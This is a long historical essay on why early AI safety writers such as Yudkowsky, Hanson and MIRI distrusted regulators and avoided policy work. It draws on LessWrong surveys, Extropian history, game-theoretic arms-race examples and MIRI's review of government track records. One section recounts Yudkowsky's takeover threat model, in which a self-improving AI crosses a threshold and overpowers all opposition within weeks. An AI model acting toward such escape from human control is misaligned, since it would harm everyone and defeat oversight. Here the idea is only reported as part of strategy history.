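Yudkowsky distrusted regulators long before Overcoming Bias. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled his father saying that today's system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, essentially a theory of regulatory capture. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out* by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, which he remembered as an answer to people who feared nuclear power and wanted to regulate it "into oblivion". He grew up thinking of scientists and engineers as the good side, and special interests and cautious committees as their opponents. In 2007 he told a commenter that he had started out as a libertarian and become less political when he realised that his opinions would make no difference to policy.

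So Hanson can't have been the original source of Yudkowsky's distrust, though he may have strengthened it. The 2008 essay suggests how. Hanson raised the subject of slow drug approval, and Yudkowsky used a statistic about it to support an attitude he had held since boyhood. The phrase about bureaucrats' career incentives may have come from Hanson, from other libertarian writing, or from Yudkowsky himself.

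He also kept this attitude when his other beliefs changed greatly. In the late 1990s he realised that a technology such as molecular nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and he later concluded that he had been badly wrong to want AI as fast as possible. Yet he wrote in 2008 that his younger self hadn't been far wrong about who the "Bad Guys" were, and he still didn't trust the people who regulated technology.

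There is much less evidence about ordinary readers. One member of LessWrong recalled in the rerun discussion that he became a libertarian through Ayn Rand in high school, then found economics blogs, and through them Overcoming Bias. Other readers may have arrived with no opinion and adopted Hanson's, but they rarely said in their comments what they had believed before they started reading. Reading Hanson's arguments didn't guarantee agreement, since many of the people who replied to his posts on banking still wanted the regulator.

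## Surveys and personal accounts of where the distrust came from

In 2009 libertarians were the largest political group among LessWrong's readers. Scott Alexander, who ran the site's early surveys, reported in *Survey Results* that 62 of the 138 people who gave a readable answer about their politics chose that label. Others refused to pick one, and some sent him manifestos instead. The libertarian share was lower in later years:

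| Year | Respondents | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45.0% | 38.4% | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36.0% | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 26.7% | 35.5% | 30.7% | 3.9% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 4.5% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
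| 2023 | 558 | 25.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 2.0% |

The percentages for 2009, 2022 and 2023 leave out people who gave no usable answer. The surveys have continued since, and the organiser planned to keep the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) open into January 2026.

The number of libertarian respondents rose from 62 in 2009 to 352 in 2011, but the number with other views grew faster. According to *2011 Survey Results*, 302 respondents had been readers since the Overcoming Bias days. If 45% of them were libertarians, they would account for about 136 of the 352, and only 27% of the other 788 respondents would be libertarians. Newcomers could therefore explain the whole fall in the libertarian share, even if nobody changed their mind.

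### What the labels hide

Social democrats became the largest group in the 2014 survey mostly because Alexander had changed the label "Socialist" to "Social Democratic", with the same description beside it. He estimated in *2014 Survey Results* that about eight percentage points' worth of liberals switched because they preferred the new name. Liberals and social democrats (socialists in 2013) together made up 66.2% of respondents in 2013 and 66.6% in 2014.

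The libertarian share depends on wording too. The 2012 survey asked about politics three times. According to *2012 Survey Results*, 30.3% of respondents chose "libertarian" from the usual five labels, and 23.5% chose it from a second list that offered "progressive" instead of "liberal". When people described their politics in their own words, 7.7% wrote "libertarian" and another 8.6% "left-libertarian". Some of the drop comes from people skipping the later questions, but many who chose "libertarian" from a short list evidently preferred a different label. In 2009, some respondents may have chosen "libertarian" without meaning it in the American, pro-market sense. One libertarian socialist explained that they chose "socialism" in 2011 because the examples beside each label made that sense clear, and that they would have chosen "libertarian" if the labels had appeared alone.

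Of the 2012 respondents, 476 also reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online quiz that measures economic and social views separately on scales from −10 to 10. They averaged −2.4 on the economic scale, which is left of centre, and −5 on the social scale, which is strongly against authority. Someone with those scores might well distrust the police more than the FDA.

The 2016 survey invited readers who had moved from LessWrong to other rationalist sites, and 3,083 people responded. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* includes a table of charitable donations that groups 1,515 people by political affiliation. Of these, 190 were libertarians and 245 left-libertarians, about 29% together, compared with 237 social democrats and 217 progressives. Yet only 26 of the 923 respondents who answered as Americans belonged to the Libertarian Party, while 358 were registered Democrats.

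None of the results in the table covers opinions of regulators. The nearest substitutes are opinions on economic policy, which respondents gave on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2014 the average answer was 3.14 on taxes and 3.21 on the minimum wage, where 3 is neutral and higher numbers mean that the respondent wanted an increase. Basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, scored 3.94. These averages don't fit a group that wants the state to do as little as possible. But they don't rule out distrust of regulators, because someone can favour generous benefits and still think that the FDA kills people by approving drugs too slowly.

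By 2022 the averages had fallen to 2.7 on taxes and 2.8 on the minimum wage, according to *2022 Survey Results*. Only 163 people answered those questions, and they were not a random sample. People who fill in a long questionnaire about a website probably like it, and the sample depends on where the organiser advertises. The libertarian share of 33.9% that year does not show a libertarian revival. Even with a random sample, it would have a margin of error of about seven points. The organiser also let people write in their own politics, which he called an "unforced error". When he removed that option in 2023, liberals were again the largest group.

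### Whether reading the blogs made people libertarian

A commenter on the 2011 results compared committed members with casual readers, measuring commitment by combining time in the community, karma (the points that readers award for good posts and comments), and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays. Among 822 respondents, the more committed were more likely to be libertarians and less likely to be socialists.

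Nearly all of this came from time in the community. People who had more karma or had read more of the Sequences were not significantly more libertarian. The commenter guessed that early readers shared the views of Overcoming Bias, "a relatively libertarian blog", and that later growth had brought in more people from outside the United States, who were more likely to be socialists.

Other beliefs followed a different pattern. Yudkowsky had argued at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and people who had more karma and had read more of his essays thought it more probable, regardless of how long they had been in the community. Either the essays persuaded readers or people who disagreed stopped reading. Neither seems to have happened much with politics. This is the best survey evidence that Overcoming Bias attracted people who were already libertarians more than it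 converted its readers. But the surveys measured how much people had read of Yudkowsky, not Hanson, and a liberal who accepted Yudkowsky's argument about the unnoticed deaths caused by regulation would still have ticked "liberal".

George Mason's other bloggers sent LessWrong few readers. In 2011, 134 people named the blog that had led them to the site. Six named Marginal Revolution, where Cowen and Tabarrok write, and 18 named Common Sense Atheism. In 2012, the figures were 6 and 20. The influence of Hanson's own ideas is clearer. In 2012, 29 people, only 2.5% of respondents, described themselves as futarchists, supporters of his proposal that voters choose a nation's goals and prediction markets choose the policies. They almost certainly got the idea from him.

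### A minority that sets the tone

Libertarians could have influenced the rest of the community without converting it. Few readers wrote anything substantial, and in 2014 only 6.8% of respondents had ever posted in LessWrong's main section. If libertarians wrote much more than their share, newcomers might have taken distrust of regulators for the community's settled opinion and adopted it as a prior. However, prolific and popular writers collect the most karma, and karma had no clear link to libertarianism in 2011, which counts against this explanation. Still, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of Overcoming Bias themselves, and the average respondent in 2009 had read about half of it, so an assumption the two shared could have had more effect than several hundred commenters.

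Alexander has since found that comments can badly misrepresent a blog's readers. From the comments on his articles about crime, he had expected his readers to want very harsh sentences. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), from the annual survey on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, covers 5,975 people. Of these, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. If the blog's own author could misjudge his audience, a newcomer to Overcoming Bias could have done the same. Readers who didn't comment also seem to have kept their own opinions despite the comments, so a vocal minority doesn't necessarily change everyone else's views.

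In one Astral Codex Ten survey, nearly 70% of readers placed themselves on the left half of the political scale, and those who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the others. Only 7.4% had a favourable view of Donald Trump in 2025. These readers are hard to compare precisely with the American public because the General Social Survey uses a seven-point political scale and the blog uses a ten-point one. The questions about AI also differ. The General Social Survey's is about whether people worry about losing jobs to AI, while the blog's is about the risk to human existence.

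Most of these readers never worked on AI safety. In the 2014 survey, only 42 respondents gave AI as their profession. The survey also asked how far they agreed with MIRI's mission, and agreement was almost unrelated to their economic views. Its correlation with support for a basic income was 0.107. The published list, which includes correlations down to about 0.1, lists no correlation between agreement with the mission and views on taxes or the minimum wage. So the readers most sympathetic to AI safety were not noticeably more hostile to government than the rest.

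*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) describes two surveys that AE Studio, a software company, ran among alignment researchers and effective altruists, with about 375 respondents in total. By 2024 the field had grown far beyond the handful of people who shaped it before 2015, and its recruits had different backgrounds from theirs. Many came through effective altruism, where about 70% of those surveyed in 2024 leaned left and 7.3% called themselves libertarians. These figures don't show what a MIRI researcher thought of regulators in 2008. The founders' own histories are better evidence of that.

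### Hayek, Xanadu and the Extropians

One reader of the 2009 results found it odd that so many libertarians were also consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, because the reader thought libertarians usually care about rights. Another replied, in the discussion under *Survey Results*, that most of the libertarian writing they had seen was by economists, who argued that governments get worse outcomes than people left to themselves. A third had grown up in Britain with Labour-voting parents and had been a socialist into their early twenties before becoming a libertarian. So some members changed their minds as adults, and they respected economic arguments. But many economists outside George Mason had been making such arguments for decades.

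Friedrich Hayek was the most important of them for the people around Hanson. In a 1945 article, "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Hayek argued that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner could collect them. Prices gather much of this information, because each buyer and seller acts on what they know and so moves the price a little. Hayek's objection to government is that even an honest planner may fail for lack of information, whereas Buchanan's public choice objection is that officials may have no reason to help the public even when they know how.

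Prediction markets apply Hayek's idea to forecasting, and Hanson was working on them long before he joined an economics department. He had studied physics and the philosophy of science at the University of Chicago, then moved to Silicon Valley in 1984 and worked on artificial intelligence at Lockheed and later at NASA. While in Silicon Valley, he got to know the programmers of Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents before the web existed. Some of them admired Hayek. One, Mark Miller, had written papers with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler on running computer systems as markets, in which programs would bid for memory and processing time. Around 1990 Hanson set up a market at Xanadu where employees could bet on questions such as whether cold fusion was real.

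He finished his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1997. Social scientists there built economic models of voting and committees and tested them in the laboratory, so he could have learned the formal side of public choice from them. His 1996 label proposal shows that he already doubted regulators before George Mason hired him in 1999, though the department may have given him colleagues who agreed.

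Hanson had also found a ready audience for these ideas among the Extropians. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, founded *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. A mailing list followed in 1991. The Extropians were strongly libertarian in those years. More's statement of their principles included "spontaneous order", a phrase associated with Hayek that describes how people can coordinate without anyone in charge. Hanson wrote for the magazine about "idea futures", his early name for prediction markets, and took part in the mailing list. Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager in the 1990s.

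Hanson and Yudkowsky had therefore both been on the libertarian Extropian list for about a decade before they blogged together. This weakens the case that the distrust came from George Mason more than anything in the surveys does. If the two men agreed about regulators in 2007, both could have been repeating what Extropians had been saying for years. Hanson's personal influence on Yudkowsky is also harder to measure, because Hanson was himself one of the Extropians on the list.

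### Science fiction, David Friedman and Silicon Valley

Yudkowsky's account starts earlier, with his father's remark about the saddle industry and the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's defence of nuclear power. He has said that he decided at sixteen to work on smarter-than-human intelligence, after reading Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who predicted that such intelligence would end the human era. Vinge's story "The Ungoverned" (1985) is set in a future Kansas with no government, where private companies sell protection, settle disputes and defeat an invading army.

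Vinge took much of that setting from the economist David Friedman, whose *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) argues that private firms could provide police and courts better than governments do. Part of Friedman's reasoning is close to public choice, since he applies the free-rider problem to getting good laws passed. A teenager could therefore have absorbed a version of the theory from a paperback without hearing of Buchanan. Friedman also had some connection to Buchanan's circle, since he taught at Virginia Tech in the late 1970s, while Buchanan's center was still there.

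An argument's content sometimes helps identify its source. Yudkowsky's 2007 remark about bureaucrats' career incentives concerns motives, which fits public choice or Friedman better than Hayek. Hanson's formal argument against bans fits none of the three, and its well-informed regulator is nearly the opposite of Hayek's planner. *Inadequate Equilibria* combines bad incentives with information that decision-makers can't get, so Yudkowsky could have drawn on both traditions or worked much of it out himself.

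Silicon Valley is a less likely source of Yudkowsky's distrust. He grew up in Chicago, and his institute moved to California only in the mid-2000s. He had formed his opinions long before the institute received support from Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor who became one of its largest early donors and wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". Silicon Valley may have had more influence on who felt at home in the institute's circle, since people in technology had grown rich in an industry with few regulators and tended to credit the lack of regulation for their success.

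Alexander's history is the hardest to explain by the blogs' influence. He ran LessWrong's first survey in 2009, when libertarians outnumbered everyone else, yet he wrote a long defence of government a few years later. In December 2013 he published "A Something Sort of Like Left-Libertarianism-ist Manifesto", which favours leaving markets fairly free and giving poor people money. He reviewed *The Machinery of Freedom* in 2015, and Friedman became a regular commenter on his blog. By 2021, when he published his best-known attack on the FDA, he had practised psychiatry for years and had seen how approval rules affected patients and their bills. If economists changed his mind, it took years, and his work as a psychiatrist may have influenced him as much as they did.

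Hanson and Yudkowsky had seen the Extropian list, but few later readers of Overcoming Bias had. Someone who found the blog at nineteen and had never thought about drug approval could have learned to distrust regulators from Hanson, an economist at George Mason who had already held that opinion in California.

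## What early AI safety writers said about working with governments

Yudkowsky distrusted regulators, but he gave other reasons for staying out of politics when he set out a strategy for AI safety in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, later listed the chapter among the core readings for *AI Risk and Opportunity*, his series of posts on strategy. Yudkowsky had worked out the argument before Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006, and he thanked Hanson, among others, for comments in a draft dated 31 August of that year (Yudkowsky 2006).

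### Plans that one defector can ruin

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to cooperate, but it can work even if a few refuse. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent, determination and money for a particular task.

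Suppose a hundred laboratories could each build a dangerous machine, and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying a ban. The chance that all obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the ban will probably fail if a single offender could destroy the world. If society can cope with up to two offenders, the ban has a 92% chance of working.

Yudkowsky called strategies that need unanimous cooperation unworkable. He thought strategies that need majority support sometimes work, but only over decades, and he advised people against starting one unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it. He warned that history books cover the movements that succeeded and leave out the far larger number that came to nothing. He wrote that raising $100 million is hard but "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change. He therefore considered local strategies the most plausible in ordinary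 circumstances.

This comparison would hold even if every official were honest and able, because it concerns how long it takes to persuade people. But it compares what it takes to start a research project with what it takes to complete a political one. An institute with $100 million can hire researchers, but they may fail, and Yudkowsky himself described their task as extremely difficult. Choosing between research and politics also requires knowing how likely each is to succeed, which he didn't estimate.

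He did say that laws would help if the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of safe AIs could protect people from a few unsafe ones. Legislators could then require researchers to publish their safety plans, or penalise those whose systems caused damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, but the world would survive them.

Yudkowsky didn't expect these conditions to hold, because he thought a sudden jump in intelligence was likely. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements. One improvement then sets off a total of

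1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667,

after which progress stops. If the average is 1.0006, the total has no limit. The physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, crossed the same line by adding one more layer of material to a pile they had been building up steadily. An AI that crossed it might overpower all opposition within weeks. A law that most laboratories obeyed would then be no protection against the one that didn't. Yudkowsky regarded this danger as a fact about what kinds of AI are possible, which people can no more vote to change than the speed of light.

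He thought that if no jump came, researchers could switch to a majoritarian strategy, and their technical work would still be useful. He compared this to driving a car over a bridge built for trucks. But by his own account a political movement takes decades to build, so people who wait to see whether takeoff is slow may not have time to build one.

Yudkowsky also considered limiting AI researchers' access to supercomputers. He could imagine rules controlling a few extremely expensive machines, but computers were everywhere and "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He expected the whole AI community to fight such a rule and thought its benefits were dubious. Yet he wouldn't have put much effort into opposing it, because he didn't think the careful researchers would need those machines. His prediction that an organised profession would resist a rule resembles public choice reasoning,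 but his main objection was that the rule wouldn't work. That objection is weaker if powerful AI needs enormous data centres, as the leading systems now do.

The 2006 draft contains one complaint about regulators. In a section on making humans more intelligent, Yudkowsky feared that agencies wouldn't approve the necessary experiments on people. Blame asymmetry would predict such caution, but he was explaining why he worked on AI instead of biology, not why he avoided officials. The published chapter omits that section.

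### Treaties and races

In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested that governments restrict dangerous technologies worldwide. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues replied in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce because AI promised large benefits and a large advantage over competitors. They added that an AI able to do AI research might become superintelligent before policy-makers could prepare.

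They didn't conclude that governments were hopeless, and they called for research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor would win. They also wanted better ways to combine expert opinions, and cited Hanson's early paper on betting markets. Here they used Hanson's work to support a proposal for improving institutions. The institute said it was too small to do all this research and hoped others would take it up.

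James Miller, an economist at Smith College, made the most detailed case that countries would race to develop AI. Muehlhauser quotes it in *Elites and AI* (2013), a collection of opinions about whether powerful people would handle AI well. Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries each choosing whether to develop AI slowly or quickly. In his scenario, going slowly is safer, but the country that goes faster is more likely to win.

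Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries go slowly, 30% if one rushes and 50% if both do. A country that rushes alone has a 90% chance of finishing first, and otherwise the odds are even. Each country values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 0 and a catastrophe at −50. These are a country's average results:

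| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 40 | −8 |
| Country rushes | 48 | 0 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 0 when both could have had 40 by going slowly. If their leaders instead value a catastrophe at −100, going slowly becomes the better choice. Against a slow rival, a country gets 35 by going slowly and 33 by rushing. Against a fast rival, it gets −23 by going slowly and −25 by rushing. Both countries then go slowly without a treaty. With these odds, the switch from rushing to going slowly comes when leaders value a catastrophe at −90.

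Leaders who expect to die in the catastrophe might well put it below −90, so self-interest can prevent the race as well as cause it. But it prevents the race only if they believe that rushing is dangerous. If they are overconfident in their engineers, they will rush even though the catastrophe terrifies them.

Miller also worried about private investors. He imagined a horse that pays well but is unlikely to win, and supposed that the world ends if it loses. Someone who would normally refuse the bet should now take it, because the money they lose would be worthless anyway. This reasoning applies only to investors whose stake is too small to affect whether the project goes ahead. The argument is close to Olson's, because each investor ignores a harm that all of them cause together.

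Hanson, the only George Mason economist in the collection, rejected Miller's gloomy argument about incentives in a short reply, calling its assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Muehlhauser complained that Hanson gave no reasons.

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who wrote about reducing future suffering, thought governments had a decent chance of being the first to build advanced AI, because their militaries wouldn't leave it to private labs forever. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he gave this as a reason to value work on cooperation. But he worried that talking too openly about a race might speed it up, a concern that doesn't depend on distrust of officials.

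### Whether leaders would save themselves

In an earlier post, Muehlhauser asked whether the world's elites would get through the creation of AI "just fine" and answered "probably not". He also set out the best argument for hope he could find, crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument is that there will probably be visible warning signs before AI becomes dangerous, leaders who see them will probably take precautions, and those precautions will probably be enough. Even if each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is only 51%.

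One point in the argument's favour was that selfishness should motivate leaders to prevent a runaway AI, since it would kill them and their families too, whereas climate change mostly threatens other people. A reader objected that AI and climate change give people the same bad incentives, because anyone who is cautious may lose money or the chance to publish first, while everyone shares the danger. Muehlhauser had different doubts. He saw more than a 10% chance that no warning would come, thought that elites often fail to act on warnings, and expected their precautions to be inadequate.

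The pessimists Muehlhauser quoted in *Elites and AI* rarely discussed what officials want. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected governments to try to slow AI down at the last minute, when it would probably be too late. The philosopher Ken Taylor thought that people "make a mess out of everything" and would do the same with AI. Muehlhauser also quoted Yudkowsky, who had been asked which political system would make many competing AIs safer than one well-designed AI. Yudkowsky answered that none would, just as no way of moving your legs would let you outrun a jet. A commenter pointed out that this claim is about competing AIs, not about whether elites would manage them badly.

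The optimists said more about incentives. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, contrasted AI with the atomic bomb. She said somebody would have gained if Germany had built the bomb and won the war, but nobody gains if an AI kills everyone, so people have good reason to solve the problem together. She was hopeful only relative to her colleagues, many of whom thought the figure under discussion, a 40% chance of human survival, was absurdly high.

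Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected people to see human-level AI coming years ahead, and governments to become more concerned as it approached. He thought each problem of controlling AI would resemble a slightly easier one that people had already faced. Poor control would also make AI less useful, so firms would have a commercial reason to improve control. This argument from self-interest depends on gradual progress, because firms can't learn from the first serious failure if it is fatal.

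Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war although more than 10,000 existed. He also thought the most powerful people tend to be the most rational. Another commenter cited Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had found politicians thoughtful and well-meaning but preoccupied with beating the other party. The commenter wondered whether any of the other people Muehlhauser quoted had ever met a politician. He suggested putting AI under a boring government department staffed by people with doctorates, and asked how hard it would be for LessWrong members to get jobs there.

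### MIRI looks at the record

MIRI then commissioned Sinick to study how governments had handled comparable problems, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. The results are in MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Sinick and Muehlhauser decided that a historical case would be informative if it had six features: the threat's timing was hard to predict, the world had little experience of it, a good outcome required difficult global coordination, it also required careful work in advance, policy-makers had strong personal incentives to solve the problem, and the stakes were global.

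The fifth feature reverses the usual public choice argument. MIRI assumed that officials would gain from good AI policy because AI's consequences would affect them too. MIRI therefore thought climate change was a poor comparison. Its worst effects fall on poor people in poor countries, so we can infer little from a failure to prevent it about how leaders would treat a threat to themselves.

Solar storms that could damage power grids were too small a problem to be comparable. The highest cost estimate Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox had been familiar for thousands of years before governments eradicated it.

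The financial crisis was the closest match to AI among the cases that Sinick examined in any detail. It hurt many powerful people, yet they didn't foresee it or coordinate to prevent it. Officials such as Lawrence Summers had dismissed the warnings of Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that regulates futures trading. Sinick attributed this to overconfidence and neglect of unlikely disasters. He also noted that no agency was responsible for some of the risks, so each could leave them to somebody else. He concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully.

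Sinick's explanation relies less on corrupt incentives than it could have. His main source was a book by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, which lists seven causes of the crisis, including lax regulation and pay schemes that rewarded bankers for recklessness. Sinick noted the bankers' bonuses but didn't ask whether the banks had lobbied for the lax rules, as a public choice economist would have.

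The free-rider problem also weakens MIRI's assumption about self-interest. An official's personal gain from working on AI risk is the value they put on their own life multiplied by how much their work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If that value is $10 million, a junior official who can lower the risk by one in a million gains $10, which is little reason to annoy a superior. A minister who can lower it by one in a thousand gains $10,000. Downs made the same calculation for voters, who have a smaller chance of making a difference. It implies that fear for their own lives should motivate a few top officials much more than the agencies beneath them.

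Even top leaders with strong incentives to avoid a disaster may not handle the risk well. Sinick looked briefly at the Cuban missile crisis, in which American and Soviet leaders had every reason to avoid a nuclear war. He thought their decisions counted against elites even if the chance of war was only about 1%. But he also read the first hundred pages of a book about the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and thought governments might have dealt with that threat surprisingly quickly.

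MIRI warned that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from so few cases. Muehlhauser kept collecting relevant passages from audiobooks but didn't analyse them. The inquiry came seven years after Yudkowsky drafted his chapter, so it can't have been why MIRI chose technical work.

### A survey that favoured regulation

In 2013 Kaj Sotala, a former MIRI researcher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed others' proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. MIRI said in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* that it would publish their survey itself because, at 60 pages with more than 250 references, it was too long for a journal, but the journal *Physica Scripta* printed a version two years later.

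*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) covered technical designs as well as treaties, worldwide surveillance, outright bans, and review boards like those that approve experiments on human subjects. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious difficulties with regulation. AI might be easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon, and the public would probably not accept mass surveillance for AI risk alone. But they noted that advanced research usually needs large investments, which governments might detect by less intrusive means, and that countries had successfully regulated many other technologies. They generally supported regulation because they thought an arms race was among the worst possible outcomes, though they weren't sure which kind of regulation would work best.

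One of the proposals they reviewed came from Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law. Posner had written about Stigler's theory of regulation in the 1970s and knew the case against regulators well, yet in 2004 he proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that endangered human survival. The law professor John McGinnis wanted governments to fund research on safe AI instead of regulating the field.

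The survey describes Hanson's view that people should worry less about giving AIs the right values and more about keeping them within a legal system that protects property and contracts. He hoped AIs would respect human property for reasons similar to those that keep younger workers from banding together to take retirees' savings. His proposal needs courts that still function and AIs that have something to lose by breaking the law, so it suits a gradual takeoff. It also shows that his distrust of regulators didn't extend to every state institution.

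### The same premises at Oxford

Nick Bostrom edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter and commented on the draft, but he wrote *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) for a different audience. It appeared in *Global Policy*, a journal read by people who work on international affairs. He argued that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in the risk of human extinction has enormous value.

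A decade earlier, Bostrom had described protection from such risks as a global public good, which markets may fail to supply. Most of the people who would benefit haven't been born, so they can't pay or vote for it. This is Olson's reasoning applied to countries and generations. Bostrom used it to argue for international action, much as Scott Alexander used the example of the polluted lake to argue for a law.

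In 2016 Bostrom, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and their colleague Carrick Flynn circulated a paper on what public policy towards superintelligent AI should aim for. They described directions in which a government should move from wherever it started, such as putting more effort into safety, sharing the benefits widely and avoiding violent disruption, but didn't propose particular laws. They expected events to move fast and to be unlike anything officials had seen before, so they wanted decision-makers who understood the technology and could act quickly. The Oxford researchers treated the speed of AI as a reason to make governments faster, whereas Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated it as a reason to get the technical work done beforehand.

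Dafoe's 2018 research agenda made politics one of the field's main subjects, including what firms, governments and the public each want from AI. Flynn was more cautious about acting on such research. He wrote in 2017 that the field first needed people who could work out which questions mattered, and he feared that pushing for specific policies too early might do harm. Like Tomasik's worry about publicity, this reason for delay doesn't require distrust of officials.

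Oxford and MIRI may have differed for reasons other than trust in government. The Oxford institute was part of a university and had philosophers and political scientists, so it could expect officials to read its papers. MIRI, a small Californian charity that recruited mathematicians, had little reason to expect that and might have chosen technical work whatever it thought of regulators.

### How often officials' motives come up

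The table sorts the main reasons for doubt or hope about governments in the documents from MIRI's circle. Muehlhauser's two posts count together.

| Document | Officials' personal incentives | Fast takeoff | International coordination | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | No | Doubt | Doubt | No |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) | No | Doubt | Doubt, but worth researching | Brief mention of biases |
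| Muehlhauser's posts (2013) | Hope | Doubt | Doubt | No |
| MIRI's inquiry (2013) | Hope, with some doubt | No | Doubt | Doubt |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) | No | Doubt | Doubt, but support for regulation | No |

All five texts treat coordination as a problem, and four treat AI takeoff as one. Only two mention officials' personal incentives, mostly as grounds for hope. None rejects policy work on the grounds that regulators serve the industries they oversee or fear blame for what they approve. When these writers worried about incentives, they usually meant those of competing countries, firms or researchers.

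Writers don't always state what everyone around them already believes, so public choice could have affected these judgements without being mentioned. Someone who thinks officials are foolish will find it easier to believe that global political change is hopelessly slow. But Yudkowsky openly criticised bureaucrats on the blog in 2007, and he had no obvious reason to hide the same opinion in a book chapter.

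Yudkowsky came closest to stating it in October 2013, in a discussion with a small group that included Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem of making AI friendly, and that he didn't expect this to change. He described MIRI's mission as "just go do it", which meant finding people who could work on the theoretical problems and raising money to pay them. These remarks express a low opinion of institutions and give a reason for doing technical work, as the third claim requires. But "civilization" includes universities and companies as well as governments, and his complaint was that nobody was working on the problem, not that officials would make it worse.

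Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin and an early critic of the institute, did argue from the motives of powerful people, but he reached the opposite conclusion. In *SIAI critique*, he predicted that rich and powerful institutions would try to manipulate the arrival of superhuman AI to protect their own positions. He thought the public could defend itself only through broad political movements and elected governments, and warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals. Olson would have doubted that such a large and scattered public could organise. In his chapter, Yudkowsky objects that Hibbard's technical proposal for making AI safe contains no method for building an AI that does what its designers mean.

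## Later explanations of why AI safety stayed out of policy

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and two days later the British government opened an international summit on the subject. That same week, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that governments would probably regulate AI without any special push from the AI safety community. He was rejecting what many people in that community had assumed, that governments would ignore the danger until it was too late. His readers on the EA Forum started asking why so few people had expected governments to act.

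Most of the answers, there and in similar discussions, are recollections by people who had come to see the choice as a mistake, and many of them wrote under pseudonyms. These recollections are weaker evidence than documents from the time, but they describe social pressures that strategy papers leave out.

### Blaming the libertarians

The commenter JWS described San Francisco Bay Area rationalists as a hive of technology-loving libertarians who assumed by default that government "doesn't know what it's doing and won't do anything". JWS also blamed AI safety's absence from policy on the community's habit of avoiding politics, its belief in fast takeoff, and its tendency to treat AI risk as a purely technical problem.

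JWS admitted that the remark about libertarians was an overly broad stereotype and later apologised for its tone. When another reader, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay on politics was quite measured, JWS replied that people had stretched it into a rule against politics, and that the community's "latent libertarianism" had probably contributed to this. JWS relied on "social experience and intuition" and didn't name anyone who had turned down policy work because of libertarian views.

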